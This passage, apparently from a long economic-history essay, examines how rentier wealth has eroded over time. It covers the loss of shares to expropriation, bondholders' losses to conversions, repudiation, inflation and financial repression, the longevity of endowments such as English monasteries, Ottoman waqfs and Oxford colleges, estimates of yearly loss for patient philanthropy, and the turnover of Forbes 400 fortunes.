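The investor who spends only 2.5 percent a year ends up with about 2 percent of the amount the index implies. This is still twice the original fortune, so the family has kept its standard of living. But if the economy grew 3 percent a year, the fortune would have had to reach about 1,920 to keep its share of the economy, and that share has fallen to roughly a tenth of its original size.

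The last row shows why adding failed markets barely changes world averages. A total loss in 2 of 23 countries costs a fully diversified investor about 9 percent of the final sum, or 0.09 percentage points a year over a century. But an investor who held everything in one of those two countries has nothing left. Averages across countries describe only the diversified investor, and many owners kept most of their wealth in their own country.

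Spreading wealth abroad reduces this danger but exposes owners to foreign revolutions, as the Parisians with Russian bonds found. War can also cut owners off from their foreign assets, as the Second World War did to Allied investors with holdings in Germany and the countries it occupied.

### What an index can't show about its owners

An index tracks assets regardless of who owns them, so it can keep growing when a family sells its shares to pay debts or divides them among five children. The companies in it also change. About 80 percent of the value of the American market in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct, according to Dimson and colleagues, so an heir who kept the same shares could have done much better or much worse than the market. But a declining industry wasn't always a bad investment. Railroad shares outperformed the American market even though railroads shrank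 from 63 percent of it to less than 1 percent.

A market index also doesn't distinguish between owners who had political power and owners who didn't. When the Nazis took a Jewish family's shares, the shares could recover after the war, but the family no longer owned them. Białkowski and Ronn would therefore record a total loss in Germany in 1933, Austria in 1938 and France in 1940, even though trading later resumed. They accept that this gives an upper bound on losses, since the regimes did not strip every investor of property. The ordinary index better reflects the returns of shareholders whom the Nazis left alone. The Jewish family's return was minus 100 percent, even though German shares averaged 7.1 percent a year in Jordà and colleagues' data.

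## How inflation, default and financial repression eroded bondholders

A government bond is about as passive as property gets, because the holder has no tenants to find and no company to watch. But the government that owes the money also controls the currency, the courts and the rules for banks, so it can reduce what it owes in several ways, some without missing a payment.

### Consols and rentes

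British consols and French rentes were perpetual bonds. The government paid interest indefinitely and never had to repay the principal, though it could redeem the bonds at face value. A French rente could pay as little as 2 francs a year, and nobody could seize it for the owner's debts (Velde 2024, *The French Public Debt in the Nineteenth Century*).

Inflation did little harm to either group of holders before 1914. The French price level was the same in 1914 as in 1820. British government bonds compounded at 4.6 percent a year after inflation from 1815 to 1869 and at 2.5 percent from 1870 to 1913, according to *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2019). The earlier buyers did better partly because interest rates fell after the Napoleonic Wars, which raised the price of their bonds.

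Falling interest rates also reduced rentiers' incomes, because governments used their right to redeem their bonds. In a conversion, the government offered holders a choice between cash at face value and a new bond with a lower rate. A French family that held 100,000 francs of 5 percent rentes in 1820 and never added to them would have received 5,000 francs a year until 1852, 4,500 francs until 1887 and 3,000 francs after that. It would have lost 40 percent of its real income without inflation or default. The family could have taken the cash, but other safe bonds would have paid no more. In Britain, £10,000 of consols paid £300 a year until 1889, £275 until 1903 and £250 afterward.

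The French conversion came late because rentiers had political allies. The finance minister tried to convert the 5 percent rentes in 1825, but the upper house of parliament blocked a compulsory conversion. The compulsory conversion happened only in 1852, after Napoleon III had replaced that house with a senate he appointed. A forced conversion to 4.5 percent in 1825 would have cost the family above 500 francs a year for 27 years. In *Aristocratic Privilege. Exploiting "Good" Institutions*, Oosterlinck, Ureche-Rangau and Vaslin use this episode to argue that creditors with seats in parliament can exploit a state as well as restrain it.

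### The bankruptcy of the two-thirds

The French rentes of the nineteenth century were what remained of a much larger debt. Lutfalla's *La « préhistoire » de la dette publique de François Ier à Waterloo* describes French public debt up to 1797 as a long martyrology of rentiers. The monarchy repeatedly let short-term debts pile up and then forced lenders to exchange them for long-term ones, as in 1759, 1770 and 1788.

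The revolutionary government at first treated its creditors better than this record suggested. It repaid about half the debt in assignats, a paper currency that people could use to buy confiscated Church land. It then printed so many assignats to pay for war that they fell to less than 1 percent of their face value. The government converted the remaining debt into a single perpetual annuity rather than let inflation destroy it too, and the annuity kept its value when metal money returned.

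In September 1797, France passed a law that preserved one-third of each creditor's claim and repaid the other two-thirds in paper that soon became worthless. The finance minister, Dominique Ramel, said he wanted to erase the consequences of past mistakes and give the state the means for its future, according to Citéco's *Two-thirds bankruptcy in France*.

A creditor with a claim of 300 francs at 5 percent had been entitled to 15 francs a year and now was entitled to 5. Investors doubted they would receive even that, and in 1802 the rente yielded 11 percent, so an income of 5 francs sold for about 45 francs, or 15 percent of the original claim. By July 1825 the same income sold for 103 francs. A family that could wait 28 years therefore recovered about a third of its capital, but one that had to sell early recovered much less.

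Creditors had little power to punish the state for this, because Napoleon did not need their loans. He paid for his wars with better tax collection and money from the countries he defeated. Public debt had fallen from 65 percent of national output in 1789 to about 10 percent in 1802.

### The tsarist bonds

French savers lost far more in Russia, where the new Soviet government repudiated all the tsars' foreign debts in 1918. About 400,000 French people held the bonds, which had paid for things like railways and the war with Japan.

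Russian bonds kept trading in Paris after the repudiation. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane, 2006) found that the price of one bond moved with the chances of a French bailout, a deal with the Soviets or a Soviet defeat in the civil war. Some of these hopes were reasonable. The White generals had promised to honor the debt, and in September 1918 the French government offered to exchange Russian bonds for its own, according to International Viewpoint's *Russian loans never die*. But the rescues the market had priced in never came, and French creditors spent 1919 to 1926 trying to recover their money (Bonin, 2018, *Les emprunts russes sur la place de Paris*).

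In 1996, Russia agreed to settle by paying France $400 million, or 2 billion francs, while the bondholders' association had claimed 160 billion francs for 4 million bonds, according to The Independent. The settlement paid 1.25 percent of the claim, or 500 francs a bond, 78 years late. Some bondholders sued for more, but a court dismissed their claims in 2015 because Russia had sovereign immunity, which protects states from many lawsuits in foreign courts, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Dismissal of Suit Brought Against the Russian Federation by French Holders*.

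The Moscow Times' *France Moves to Settle Tsarist Debts* reported that the agreement allowed Russia to sell new bonds in France and helped it join the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments. These benefits are probably why Russia paid even as much as it did.

### Inflation in Germany and France

German savers lost almost everything even though the government never repudiated its debt. Prices rose by a factor of 2.4 during the First World War, and the government then continued creating money to cover its deficits. When it stabilized the currency in November 1923, one new mark replaced a trillion old ones, so a bond with a face value of 10,000 old marks was worth a hundred-millionth of a new mark.

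The government later restored a small part of these claims. Time's *GERMANY*, a contemporary news item, described a decree that restored private bonds and mortgages to 10 percent of their original gold value and suspended payments on public debt at least until Germany had finished paying reparations. A law of July 1925 also treated the state's creditors worse than private ones, raising most mortgages to 25 percent but government bonds to only 2.5 percent, with more for people who had held the bonds since before July 1920.

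German savers could vote, which may have helped them win the revaluation but had not prevented the inflation. *Inflation, Revaluation, and the Crisis of Middle-Class Politics* (2008) traces the breakup of the German party system from 1923 to 1928, which was well advanced before the depression or the rise of the Nazis.

French inflation was slower but lasted longer. Piketty put it at more than 13 percent a year from 1913 to 1950, which multiplied prices about a hundredfold. The family with 3,000 francs a year from rentes would have received every coupon, but by 1950 its income bought only what 30 francs had bought in 1913. With steady inflation at that rate, all 37 years of coupons on a 3 percent rente would have been worth about 22 percent of its face value in 1913 money. That was a better return than Russian bonds gave, but the capital lost nearly all its value in both cases. A French saver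 who swapped Russian bonds for French ones in 1918 avoided the repudiation but still lost most of the money to inflation.

By 1923 investors in bonds and similar claims had lost seven-eighths of their real value in France, eleven-twelfths in Italy and virtually everything in Germany, according to Keynes's *Essays in Persuasion*. Writing at the time, Keynes thought the loss had come so fast, and alongside so many worse ones, that people had not yet grasped its size. He also thought savers should have expected something like it. He wrote in *A Tract on Monetary Reform* that every prolonged war or great social upheaval on record had changed the legal tender, and that money had lost value almost continuously since the earliest records. The stable prices of the nineteenth century were the exception.

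### How financial repression works

After the Second World War, many governments used financial repression to reduce their debts without hyperinflation or open default. Financial repression means holding interest rates low and obliging savers to lend to the state, often while inflation is higher than the interest rate. Reinhart and Sbrancia (2011), in *The Liquidation of Government Debt*, measured how much this saved 12 governments between 1945 and 1980.

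A cap on interest rates works only if savers can't easily take their money elsewhere. American regulators limited what banks could pay on savings accounts, and the Federal Reserve kept the yield on the longest taxable Treasury bonds at or below 2.5 percent until 1951. Americans could not legally hold gold coins or bullion until the end of 1974. Other countries made it hard to move money abroad or required pension funds to buy government debt. In 1951 the US Treasury offered bondholders a slightly higher rate if they exchanged their marketable bonds for ones they could not sell. William McChesney Martin, the Treasury official in charge, admitted to the Federal Reserve that this was "an attempt to lock up as much as possible".

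If a bond pays 3 percent while inflation is 6 percent, its real return is 1.03 / 1.06 − 1, or about −2.8 percent a year. The holder loses purchasing power even if he reinvests every coupon at the same rate, and a rentier who spends the coupons loses it faster.

| Years | Real value if the holder reinvests the coupons | Real value of income and principal if the holder spends the coupons |
|---|---|---|
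| 10 | 75% | 56% |
| 20 | 56% | 31% |
| 30 | 42% | 17% |

Part of such a loss can come from inflation that nobody expected, which would have hurt bondholders even in a free market. Reinhart and Sbrancia separate the two effects with this formula:

loss compared with a free market = (f − i) / (1 + e) + [(1 + i) / (1 + e)] × (p − e) / (1 + p)

Here i is the rate the bond pays, f is the rate a free market would have set, e is expected inflation and p is actual inflation. The first term is the effect of repression and the second is the effect of unexpected inflation. If savers expected 4 percent inflation and a free market would have paid them 7 percent, the holder of the 3 percent bond loses 5.7 percentage points a year, 3.8 from repression and 1.9 from unexpected inflation. A government with debts equal to a year's national output would save 5.7 percent of output every year.

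The actual savings averaged between 1 and 5 percent of national output a year. In the United States they were 1 to 2.1 percent a year, or up to 76 percent of a year's output over the 36 years. In most of the countries, the real interest rate on government debt was negative in about half or more of those years.

| Country | Average real rate on government debt, 1945–1980 | Share of years below zero | Worst year |
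|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.3% | 50% | −13.6% (1946) |
| United Kingdom | −1.7% | 67% | −11.2% (1975) |
| Japan | −2.7% | 50% | −65.6% (1946) |
| Italy | −4.6% | 56% | −56.8% (1945) |
| France | −6.6% | 65% | −34.5% (1948) |
| Argentina | −21.5% | 94% | −73.5% (1976) |

The estimates of savings depend on a guess about the real rate a free market would have paid, which nobody can observe. Reinhart and Sbrancia assumed between 1 and 3 percent. The negative rates don't depend on that assumption, and inflation surprises explain only a minority of them. As a rough comparison, Britain took about 40 years after the Napoleonic Wars to cut its debt from 260 percent of output to about 100 percent. After 1947 it achieved a similar reduction in 20 years, although the economy grew at about the same rate in both periods.

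Financial repression complicates the argument that political power protects owners, because it eroded the wealth of British and American bondholders even though they could vote and their governments paid every coupon. Reinhart and Sbrancia point out that most voters don't notice a tax made up of banking rules and moderate inflation, so politicians risk less by using it than by raising an ordinary tax or defaulting. The same erosion threatened people who had never chosen to lend, such as landlords and samurai whom the Japanese government compensated with bonds.

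Keynes had anticipated much of this. In 1940 he called inflation a "mighty tax gatherer", though he preferred a single tax on wealth after the war, which he did not expect governments to adopt. He described the ruin of savers as a great injury in 1923 and looked forward to the euthanasia of the rentier in 1936. These views are compatible because inflation destroys existing savings, while euthanasia would let rentiers keep their capital but earn nothing on it. Someone with 100 units who spends 4 a year can live for 25 years at a real return of zero, but only about 19 years at −2.8 percent.

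Interest rates were low after 1945, but not because capital had become abundant, as Keynes had predicted in describing the "euthanasia of the rentier". Economies grew faster between 1945 and 1980 than in the decades that followed, and a basic growth model predicts higher real interest rates when growth is faster. Real rates were lower instead, which Reinhart and Sbrancia take as evidence that government controls were holding them down. Once governments removed the controls, real rates and rentiers' incomes rose again.

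### Why foreign bonds paid better

Investors who lent to foreign governments did much better on average, even though those governments often defaulted. Meyer and colleagues collected monthly prices for 1,552 bonds that 91 countries had issued in pounds or dollars between 1815 and 2016. A portfolio of all the bonds returned an average of 6.9 percent a year after inflation, or 5.8 percent compounded. The 6.9 percent average is about 4 percentage points more than British or American government bonds returned.

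Most defaults were partial. Meyer and colleagues found that creditors in 313 debt restructurings lost an average of 44 percent of the value of their old claims. Complete repudiations like those in Russia, China in 1949 and Cuba in 1960 were rare. On average, investors who bought two years before a default had broken even four years after it, but in the worst quarter of cases they had still not broken even after six years.

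These averages probably overstate what a passive rentier would have earned. They leave out 1974 to 1994, when few such bonds existed and banks took most of the losses from the debt crisis of the 1980s. They also describe a portfolio spread across the whole market, while Russian bonds compounded at only 0.1 percent a year between 1820 and 1973 and Chinese bonds lost money. An older study by Lindert and Morton of ten countries from 1850 to 1983 found a real return of only 2.5 percent. It followed investors who bought each bond at issue and never sold, which is closer to what many rentiers did. It also gave more weight to Russia and Turkey and included municipal and corporate bonds, which paid less.

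Still, foreign bonds clearly did better than domestic ones under repression, partly because lenders charged for the risk. Coupons averaged 5.6 percent a year and made up about 70 percent of the return before inflation. That average was close to the compound real return, so a rentier who spent the coupons would have kept roughly the same real capital over two centuries.

The currency of the debt also mattered. Argentina could inflate away debts in pesos, but it could not print dollars, and it defaulted on its foreign debt in 1982. Foreign law sometimes protected bondholders. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, some creditors with bonds under English law refused the exchange, and Greece kept paying them in full. But the tsarist bondholders' lawsuits failed because the courts had no jurisdiction over the debtor.

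Lenders could also refuse new loans, and organizations such as the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders in London negotiated for them as a group. This pressure could take decades to work. In 1834, Portugal repudiated the bonds of a defeated claimant to the throne. French bondholders then boycotted new Portuguese loans, but they did not get a settlement until 1891.

### Long bonds since 2021

Holders of long government bonds have recently suffered large losses even in free markets. Thirty-year US Treasury bonds yielded about 2 percent at the end of 2021 and about 5 percent in October 2023. A 2 percent bond bought at face value at the start would have lost about 45 percent of its price by the end. Consumer prices rose about 10 percent over the same period, so the real value of the capital fell by about half.

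Nobody held yields down as inflation rose, so this was not repression, and new buyers could earn much more than before. For a rentier who planned to hold the bond for 30 years, the fall in price mattered less than the fixed coupon's loss of purchasing power, which was already about 9 percent. At the end of 2021, even 30-year American inflation-protected bonds had a real yield slightly below zero, so a buyer could get a guaranteed real income for 30 years only by using up the capital. Keynes's prediction briefly looked right for the safest assets, but by late 2023 the real yield on these bonds was above 2 percent.

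Economists disagree about how much repression had returned before then. Reinhart and Sbrancia found that short-term real rates in advanced economies averaged −0.5 percent from 2008 to 2012. They point to European bank rules that treated a government's bonds in its own currency as risk-free. They also point to Spain's social security reserve fund, which raised the share of its holdings in Spanish government bonds from 50 percent in 2007 to 97.5 percent in 2012. But regulators presented the bank rules as a way to make banks safer, and a weak economy would have lowered interest rates anyway.

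The Society of Professional Economists' *Beware of financial repression* cites an IMF working paper that credits low interest rates and inflation together with cutting America's debt ratio by more than 50 percent between World War II and the early 1970s, but cautions that the effects of repression are hard to separate from those of ordinary inflation. The distinction matters little to bondholders, since a bond with a 3 percent coupon loses the same purchasing power under 6 percent inflation either way.

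## How long endowments, waqfs and trusts have lasted

A family that lives on bonds can lose its wealth by overspending or by dividing the bonds among too many children, even if the state takes nothing. Founders create endowments to prevent this. They hand land or money to trustees, who must keep the capital and spend the income on a stated purpose, such as a school, a hospital or the founder's descendants. The heirs don't own the capital, so they can't squander it. But trustees can still mismanage it, inflation can erode it and a state can seize it.

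Founders often wanted these gifts to last forever, so it is fairly easy to tell when one has failed. The monks, scholars and pensioners who lived on them were close to passive rentiers, since they drew income from property they could not sell and often did not manage.

### The objection to rule by dead founders

Turgot, who later became France's finance minister, made the classic case against endowments in "Fondation", a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*. He judged them only by how useful they were to the public, according to *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs*. He thought they locked up capital that could have been invested productively, and that their charity encouraged idleness. If everyone who had ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, people would eventually have had to dig up the graves to grow food. He concluded that governments were free to abolish old endowments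 or change their purpose.

In Britain, Hobhouse argued in *The dead hand* (1880) that the wishes of the dead should not stand in the way of the living. A commission under Lord Brougham had found 29,000 endowed charities, and Gladstone estimated in 1863 that charities had an income of £3 million a year, exempt from ordinary taxes, according to *Lands and Property in Mortmain*.

People may stop giving if governments rewrite their gifts. The Spectator, reviewing Hobhouse's book, pointed out that the Reformation began with wholesale attacks on endowments but ended with many new ones. The new donors presumably chose causes that the Protestant state approved of, though, so their gifts don't show that anyone would endow a cause the state was likely to suppress.

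### The English monasteries

Landowners founded about 600 monasteries in England in the century after the Norman Conquest of 1066, according to *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015). The patron gave land, and the monks lived on its income and prayed for him. Kings had reason to dislike these gifts because the land no longer yielded feudal dues. Statutes of 1279 and 1290 prohibited new gifts but let the monks keep the land they already had.

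In 1535 England and Wales had 825 monasteries. Together with the cathedrals and parish churches, they owned about a third of the land. Henry VIII, who had declared himself head of the Church the year before, ordered a survey of its income, and between 1536 and 1540 Parliament transferred all the monasteries to the Crown. Henry had meant to keep the land and live on its revenue, but he soon began selling it to pay for a war with France. Buyers usually paid 20 times the land's annual income, which gave them a yield of 5 percent.

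The monks and nuns generally received pensions, so many of them kept an income for life even though their institutions lost everything. Some of the buyers were bailiffs and stewards who had collected the rents or represented the monasteries in public life, which left them well placed to acquire the property.

The monasteries had some political power, since about thirty abbots sat in the House of Lords, but this did not save them from a king whom most lay landowners supported. The buyers of their land were much better protected. When the Catholic queen Mary I came to the throne in 1553, she refounded a few monasteries but had to let the new owners keep their land, because too many of them sat in Parliament.

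The seizure had precedents. Heldring and colleagues note that the Crown had already dissolved priories that depended on French monasteries, and that Cardinal Wolsey had closed some twenty monasteries to fund a college at Oxford and a school in Ipswich. By 1530 there had been no general confiscation for more than four centuries, but these smaller ones were a warning.

### How a waqf protected wealth

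A waqf is an Islamic endowment whose assets are meant to serve the founder's stated purpose forever. Its legal form began to take shape around 755 (Kuran 2001, *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*). The founder declared that a property, usually land or buildings, could never be sold or inherited. A manager called a mutawalli ran it under the supervision of a local judge. Waqfs paid for mosques, schools, hospitals, water supplies and the care of storks. By the end of the eighteenth century, the roughly 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income equal to about a third of the state's revenue.

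Many founders set up waqfs to protect their families' wealth as well as to help the public. Sultans regularly confiscated private property, including the estates of their officials, but they were reluctant to seize a waqf because it was sacred. A founder could appoint himself as its first manager, hire his relatives and name his descendants as beneficiaries. In eighteenth-century Turkey, members of the ruling class founded 80 to 90 percent of all waqfs. About 75 percent of the new foundations were family waqfs that also gave some of their income to outsiders, 18 percent were purely charitable and 7 percent served only the family.

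Waqf status gave property some protection from confiscation, but not complete protection. In the 250 years before 1517, six rulers of Egypt tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of villages from waqfs to pay for his army and public works. The backlash influenced the struggle over his succession, and his son Bayezid II gave the land back.

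### Rigid terms and dishonest managers

Founders could not foresee how their property would need to change, but the law required managers to follow their instructions exactly. A manager could not spend a caravan inn's endowment on a port after trade moved to another route, or plant apple trees on a farm if the deed specified cabbages. In 1789 the manager of a soup kitchen in Jerusalem, founded 237 years earlier by the wife of Suleyman the Magnificent, decided not to hire a money changer because the deed had not provided for one.

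Some founders allowed changes, and sympathetic judges permitted others. But Kuran argues that people who had to bend the rules to keep a waqf working also learned to bend them for their own benefit. A manager could exchange a waqf's good farm for his uncle's bad one if a judge took a bribe. Tenants whose leases were repeatedly renewed began to pass them on to their children, and eventually claimed to own the land. The Jerusalem soup kitchen was supposed to help the needy and the devout, but by the eighteenth century an Ottoman governor and some of the city's richest families were drawing income from it.

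Fixed terms could badly damage cash waqfs, which lent money at interest. Founders often set the interest rate permanently. When market rates rose, managers could borrow from their own waqf at the old rate and lend to moneylenders in Istanbul or Ankara at a higher one. Only about a fifth of cash waqfs survived for more than a century. A constant loss rate of about 1.6 percent a year would explain this, even without a revolution.

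### State control in the nineteenth century

An Ottoman adviser proposed abolishing family waqfs in 1630, but the state took general control only in 1839, when it placed all waqfs under a ministry. Over the following decades, the ministry spent their income on palaces, streetcars and foreign debt. The waqfs still existed legally, but thousands of families lost income they had treated as their own.

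Egypt formally nationalized all existing waqf land in 1812. People soon founded huge new waqfs. In the 1860s the government ordered charitable waqfs to pay their revenues into a common treasury, but waqfs still held about an eighth of Egypt's cultivated land in the 1920s. This recovery shows that owners still wanted the protection of a waqf, but it did not help the beneficiaries of the waqfs nationalized in 1812.

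In September 1952, two months after army officers overthrew the king, Egypt abolished family waqfs. The property went to the founder if he was alive and otherwise mainly to the beneficiaries, so abolition did not by itself make them poorer. They now owned the land outright, but a land reform passed the same month limited how much each of them could keep.

Kuran says that corruption made waqfs easier to seize because fewer people still regarded them as sacred. This is plausible, but governments probably acted mainly because they were short of money, European creditors wanted to be repaid, and reformers wanted to weaken the clerics who lived on waqf income. Kuran also says that the reformers exaggerated how inefficient waqfs were. Henry VIII's commissioners had likewise collected scandals about the monks before Parliament closed the monasteries. In both cases, a bad reputation made it politically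 easier for the state to seize property it already wanted.

Waqfs also had little political power of their own. Kuran (2013) argues in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* that each waqf existed to provide its own service under its founder's terms, so it could not join a lasting political coalition. Even 20,000 waqfs could not easily act together against a sultan who wanted their income.

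### Endowments that lasted for centuries

The Fan lineage's charitable estate in Suzhou, China, lasted for about 900 years. The statesman Fan Zhongyan founded it around 1050 with roughly 1,000 mu of land, or about 150 acres. The rents paid for rice, clothing, weddings and funerals for his relatives, who then numbered about ninety. War nearly destroyed the estate in the twelfth century, but his descendants restored it. It survived changes of dynasty and ended with the communist land reform around 1950.

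The Fans had some political power for most of this time. Some held office, and successive governments admired the founder and approved of lineages that looked after their own poor. As a family grows, its endowment's income is also spread over more people. If every descendant has two children and no cousins marry, one founder has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. A family endowment can therefore keep its real income for 300 years and still end up paying each beneficiary very little.

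Several colleges at Oxford and Cambridge have drawn part of their income from rents since the Middle Ages. A legal scholar whom Kuran cites says the 1264 statutes of Merton College, Oxford, would have qualified as a waqf if they had been in Arabic. In 1545 Parliament gave Henry VIII the power to dissolve the colleges. He had their wealth surveyed but left them alone, and in 1546 he founded Trinity College, Cambridge.

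The colleges of Oxford and Cambridge were more useful to the state than the monasteries, because they trained its clergy and many of its officials. From 1604 to 1950 the two universities also elected their own members of Parliament. A law of 1576 protected the colleges against inflation by making tenants pay a third of the rent in grain or its current cash value. French rentes had no similar protection, and inflation after 1914 reduced their real value.

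*The Rate of Return on Real Estate* (Chambers, Spaenjers and Steiner, 2021) uses the accounts of four large Oxford and Cambridge colleges to estimate their property returns from 1901 to 1983. After costs and inflation, returns ranged from about 2.3 percent a year on housing to 4.5 percent on farmland. Rents hardly grew after inflation. A college that spent all its rent would have stayed about as rich as before, much like a shareholder in the Bazacle mill, while the British economy grew several times larger.

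Today's colleges are also only the ones that survived. Oxford's monastic colleges, including Canterbury College and Durham College, closed with the monasteries. The survivors did not keep all their original purposes. All Souls College, founded in 1438, was supposed to pray for the dead of the Hundred Years' War, but it has long since become a research institution.

### Franklin, Thellusson and the limits on accumulation

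An endowment that reinvests its income could in theory become enormous. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, tested this by leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young married craftsmen at 5 percent interest. After 100 years, each city would spend £100,000 on public works and let the remaining £31,000 or so grow for another century. Franklin calculated that each fund would then be worth £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his time. Reinvesting everything for 200 years would have given each city about £17.3 million, or $77 million.

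In 1990 Franklin's Boston fund held almost $5 million, roughly a quarter of his target, and his Philadelphia fund held a little over $2 million, little more than a tenth of his target. Some borrowers did not repay, and the supply of suitable craftsmen shrank as apprenticeships declined. Boston put most of its money into an insurance company instead of loans, which helps explain why it did better.

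Both funds still did well by the standards of ordinary fortunes. American consumer prices rose roughly fifteenfold over the two centuries, so Boston's final sum had about 75 times the purchasing power of the original gift, even though the city had already spent part of the money. The beneficiaries were two city governments in a country that was not conquered and had no revolution after the gift.

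Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, tried something similar for his family. He left about £600,000 to accumulate until every son and grandson alive at his death had died, and then pass to his male descendants. His family challenged the will, but the House of Lords upheld it in 1805. The last of those sons and grandsons died in 1856. At 5 percent a year, the money would have grown to about £10.7 million, but legal costs and poor management left little more than the original sum.

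English courts already had a rule against perpetuities, which limited how long owners could delay the point at which someone would definitely own their property. The usual limit was the lifetime of a person already alive plus 21 years. Kuran traces English resistance to such arrangements to the fourteenth century, and notes that a French law of 1560 stopped founders from binding more than two generations. Thellusson's will complied with the English rule because everyone whose lifetime he used to set the delay was alive when he died.

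Parliament responded in 1800 with a separate limit on how long trusts could accumulate income, usually 21 years after the donor's death. Lawmakers feared that a few private funds might come to own a large part of the country, and they disliked wills that left living relatives poor to enrich people not yet born. In the twentieth century, the American lawyer Jonathan Holdeen set up trusts meant to accumulate income for 500 to 1,000 years and then pay for the government of Pennsylvania. The state's courts stopped the accumulation and had the income paid to a church organization.

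These limits have since weakened. England abolished the limit on accumulation for most new private trusts in 2009 but kept a 21-year limit for charities. South Dakota has allowed private trusts to last forever since 1983. Trusts created under the looser rules are too young to show how long they can last.

### Estimates of yearly loss

Patient philanthropy means investing money for decades or centuries before giving it away. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concludes that donors who care as much about the future as the present should usually invest most of their resources. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, examined the idea in *Investing to Give* and started a fund for it in 2021.

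Patient philanthropy is attractive because of compound growth. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* gives an example in which $10 billion growing at 7 percent a year becomes $8.68 trillion after a century. At 4.7 percent, the compound real return on shares in rich countries since 1870, it becomes about $1 trillion. Either sum is useful only if nobody seizes it and the trustees still want what the founder wanted.

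Trammell very tentatively estimated on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that the combined rate of expropriation and drift from the founder's values was about 0.5 percent a year for institutions that had clear values and explicitly aimed to last. He based this on a cursory look at foundations and similar institutions of the past thousand years.

Expropriation alone looks rarer if one counts only general confiscations. Of the 23 markets with records since 1900, two, Russia and China, had total losses, a rate of about 0.07 percent per country per year up to 2018. If both estimates were right, most of the danger to a long-lived fund would come from targeted seizures, bad management and drift rather than revolutions.

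Drift is hard to measure because an institution can change its purpose without losing any money. Henry and Edsel Ford left the Ford Foundation the equivalent of about $4 billion. It has since given away more than $50 billion in today's dollars and still has about $16 billion, according to *In Defense of the Forever Foundation*. But the Adam Smith Institute's *The Betrayal of Founders* treats the foundation as a case of drift, because Henry Ford championed free enterprise and distrusted professional charity. The institute campaigns for free markets, so its view is unsurprising, but Henry Ford's grandson also complained about the foundation's attitude to capitalism when he resigned from its board in 1976.

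Individuals drift from their original goals faster than institutions do. Surveys of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, suggest that about 60 percent of members were still involved after four or five years.

| Evidence | Implied loss per year | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| General confiscation of shares in 23 countries, 1900–2018 | 0.07% | 93% |
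| English monasteries, one general seizure in about 450 years | 0.2% | 80% |
| Trammell's estimate for institutions | 0.5% | 61% |
| Ottoman cash waqfs | 1.6% | 20% |
| Individual members of the effective altruism movement | 10–12% | almost none |

### How survivorship bias affects the estimates

Trammell's estimate is probably too low, because a quick look at the past thousand years mostly turns up institutions that lasted long enough to become famous. At a loss rate of 1.6 percent a year, only about eight of every 1,000 endowments would last 300 years.

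This problem affects the figure for cash waqfs less, because founders had to register a waqf with a court, which lets historians find small ones that failed as well as large ones that survived. But cash waqfs with fixed interest rates were unusually fragile, and waqfs that owned land probably lasted longer. The true rate for a well-designed endowment may be between 0.5 and 1.6 percent, though the evidence is too thin to be confident.

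Counting failures can also mislead in the opposite direction, because endowments often fail together. Trammell imagines a region with a 0.5 percent chance each year of a wave of expropriation, such as a conquest. A waqf there has a 0.7 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If its founder split it into a billion tiny waqfs, a single conquest could destroy them all, and a historian who counted the failures might conclude that the chance of survival was less than one in a billion.

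For the same reason, the 825 closed monasteries are evidence of one general seizure in roughly 450 years, not of 825 independent events. One seizure in that time is consistent with a yearly risk anywhere from about 0.02 to 1 percent. *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* (2017) describes how the Revolution likewise ended a whole class of school endowments in a few years.

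A trust can also lose real value over a century without being seized. The Michigan lumber baron Wellington Burt died in 1919 and left most of his fortune in a trust that his descendants did not receive until 2011. By then it was worth about $100 million, roughly a quarter of its original real value, although American shares had multiplied many times over in the same period.

Donors can reduce the risk of losing everything by dividing their money among several independent funds. At a loss rate of 1.6 percent a year, one fund has an 80 percent chance of disappearing within a century, while ten independent funds have only about an 11 percent chance of all disappearing. Either way, the expected amount left is about a fifth of what the money would have become without such losses. Spreading the funds across countries makes them more independent than giving them separate managers in the same country.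 The English monasteries, for example, had separate lands and managers, but Parliament took them all within four years.

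## What tracing families shows about inherited fortunes

Most rich families have had no trustees to stop them from spending or dividing their capital. Studies that trace such families through American rich lists find that great fortunes fade within a few generations. This seems incompatible with studies that trace them by surname, which find that families who were rich in 1427 or 1858 are still richer than average today.

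### Three ways to follow a family

The simplest method is to compare rich lists from different years. Forbes has published estimates of the 400 largest American fortunes since 1982, so a researcher can check which families reappear. But a family can drop off the list without losing money, either because newcomers raise the cutoff or because heirs divide the fortune. In 2014 the cutoff was about $1.5 billion. If three heirs had split a $3 billion fortune equally that year and Forbes had counted them separately, none would have made the list.

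A second method is to match the wills of parents and children. England and Wales have kept a central register of estates since 1858, which covers both modest and large estates. These records omit anything that parents gave away before they died. The size of an estate also depends a lot on luck, since someone who dies after ten years in a nursing home may leave much less than an equally rich sibling who dies suddenly.

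The third method treats everyone with the same rare surname as one large family. Researchers can then cover centuries without reconstructing every family tree, but they lose track of daughters who change their names when they marry. They also can't distinguish an heir who kept the family money from a cousin who made a new fortune.

### Turnover on the Forbes 400

Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, followed the families on the 1982 list until 2014, mainly to rebut Piketty. Only 34 of the original people were still on the list. Many of the others had died, so the paper also counted relatives with the same surname. By that measure, 69 of the 297 original families remained, and they held 39 percent of the list's total wealth.

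Heirs lost ground faster than founders. Among people who had ranked in the top 30, founders' wealth fell by 1.1 percent a year relative to the list's average, compared with 3.2 percent for the second generation and 6 percent for the third.

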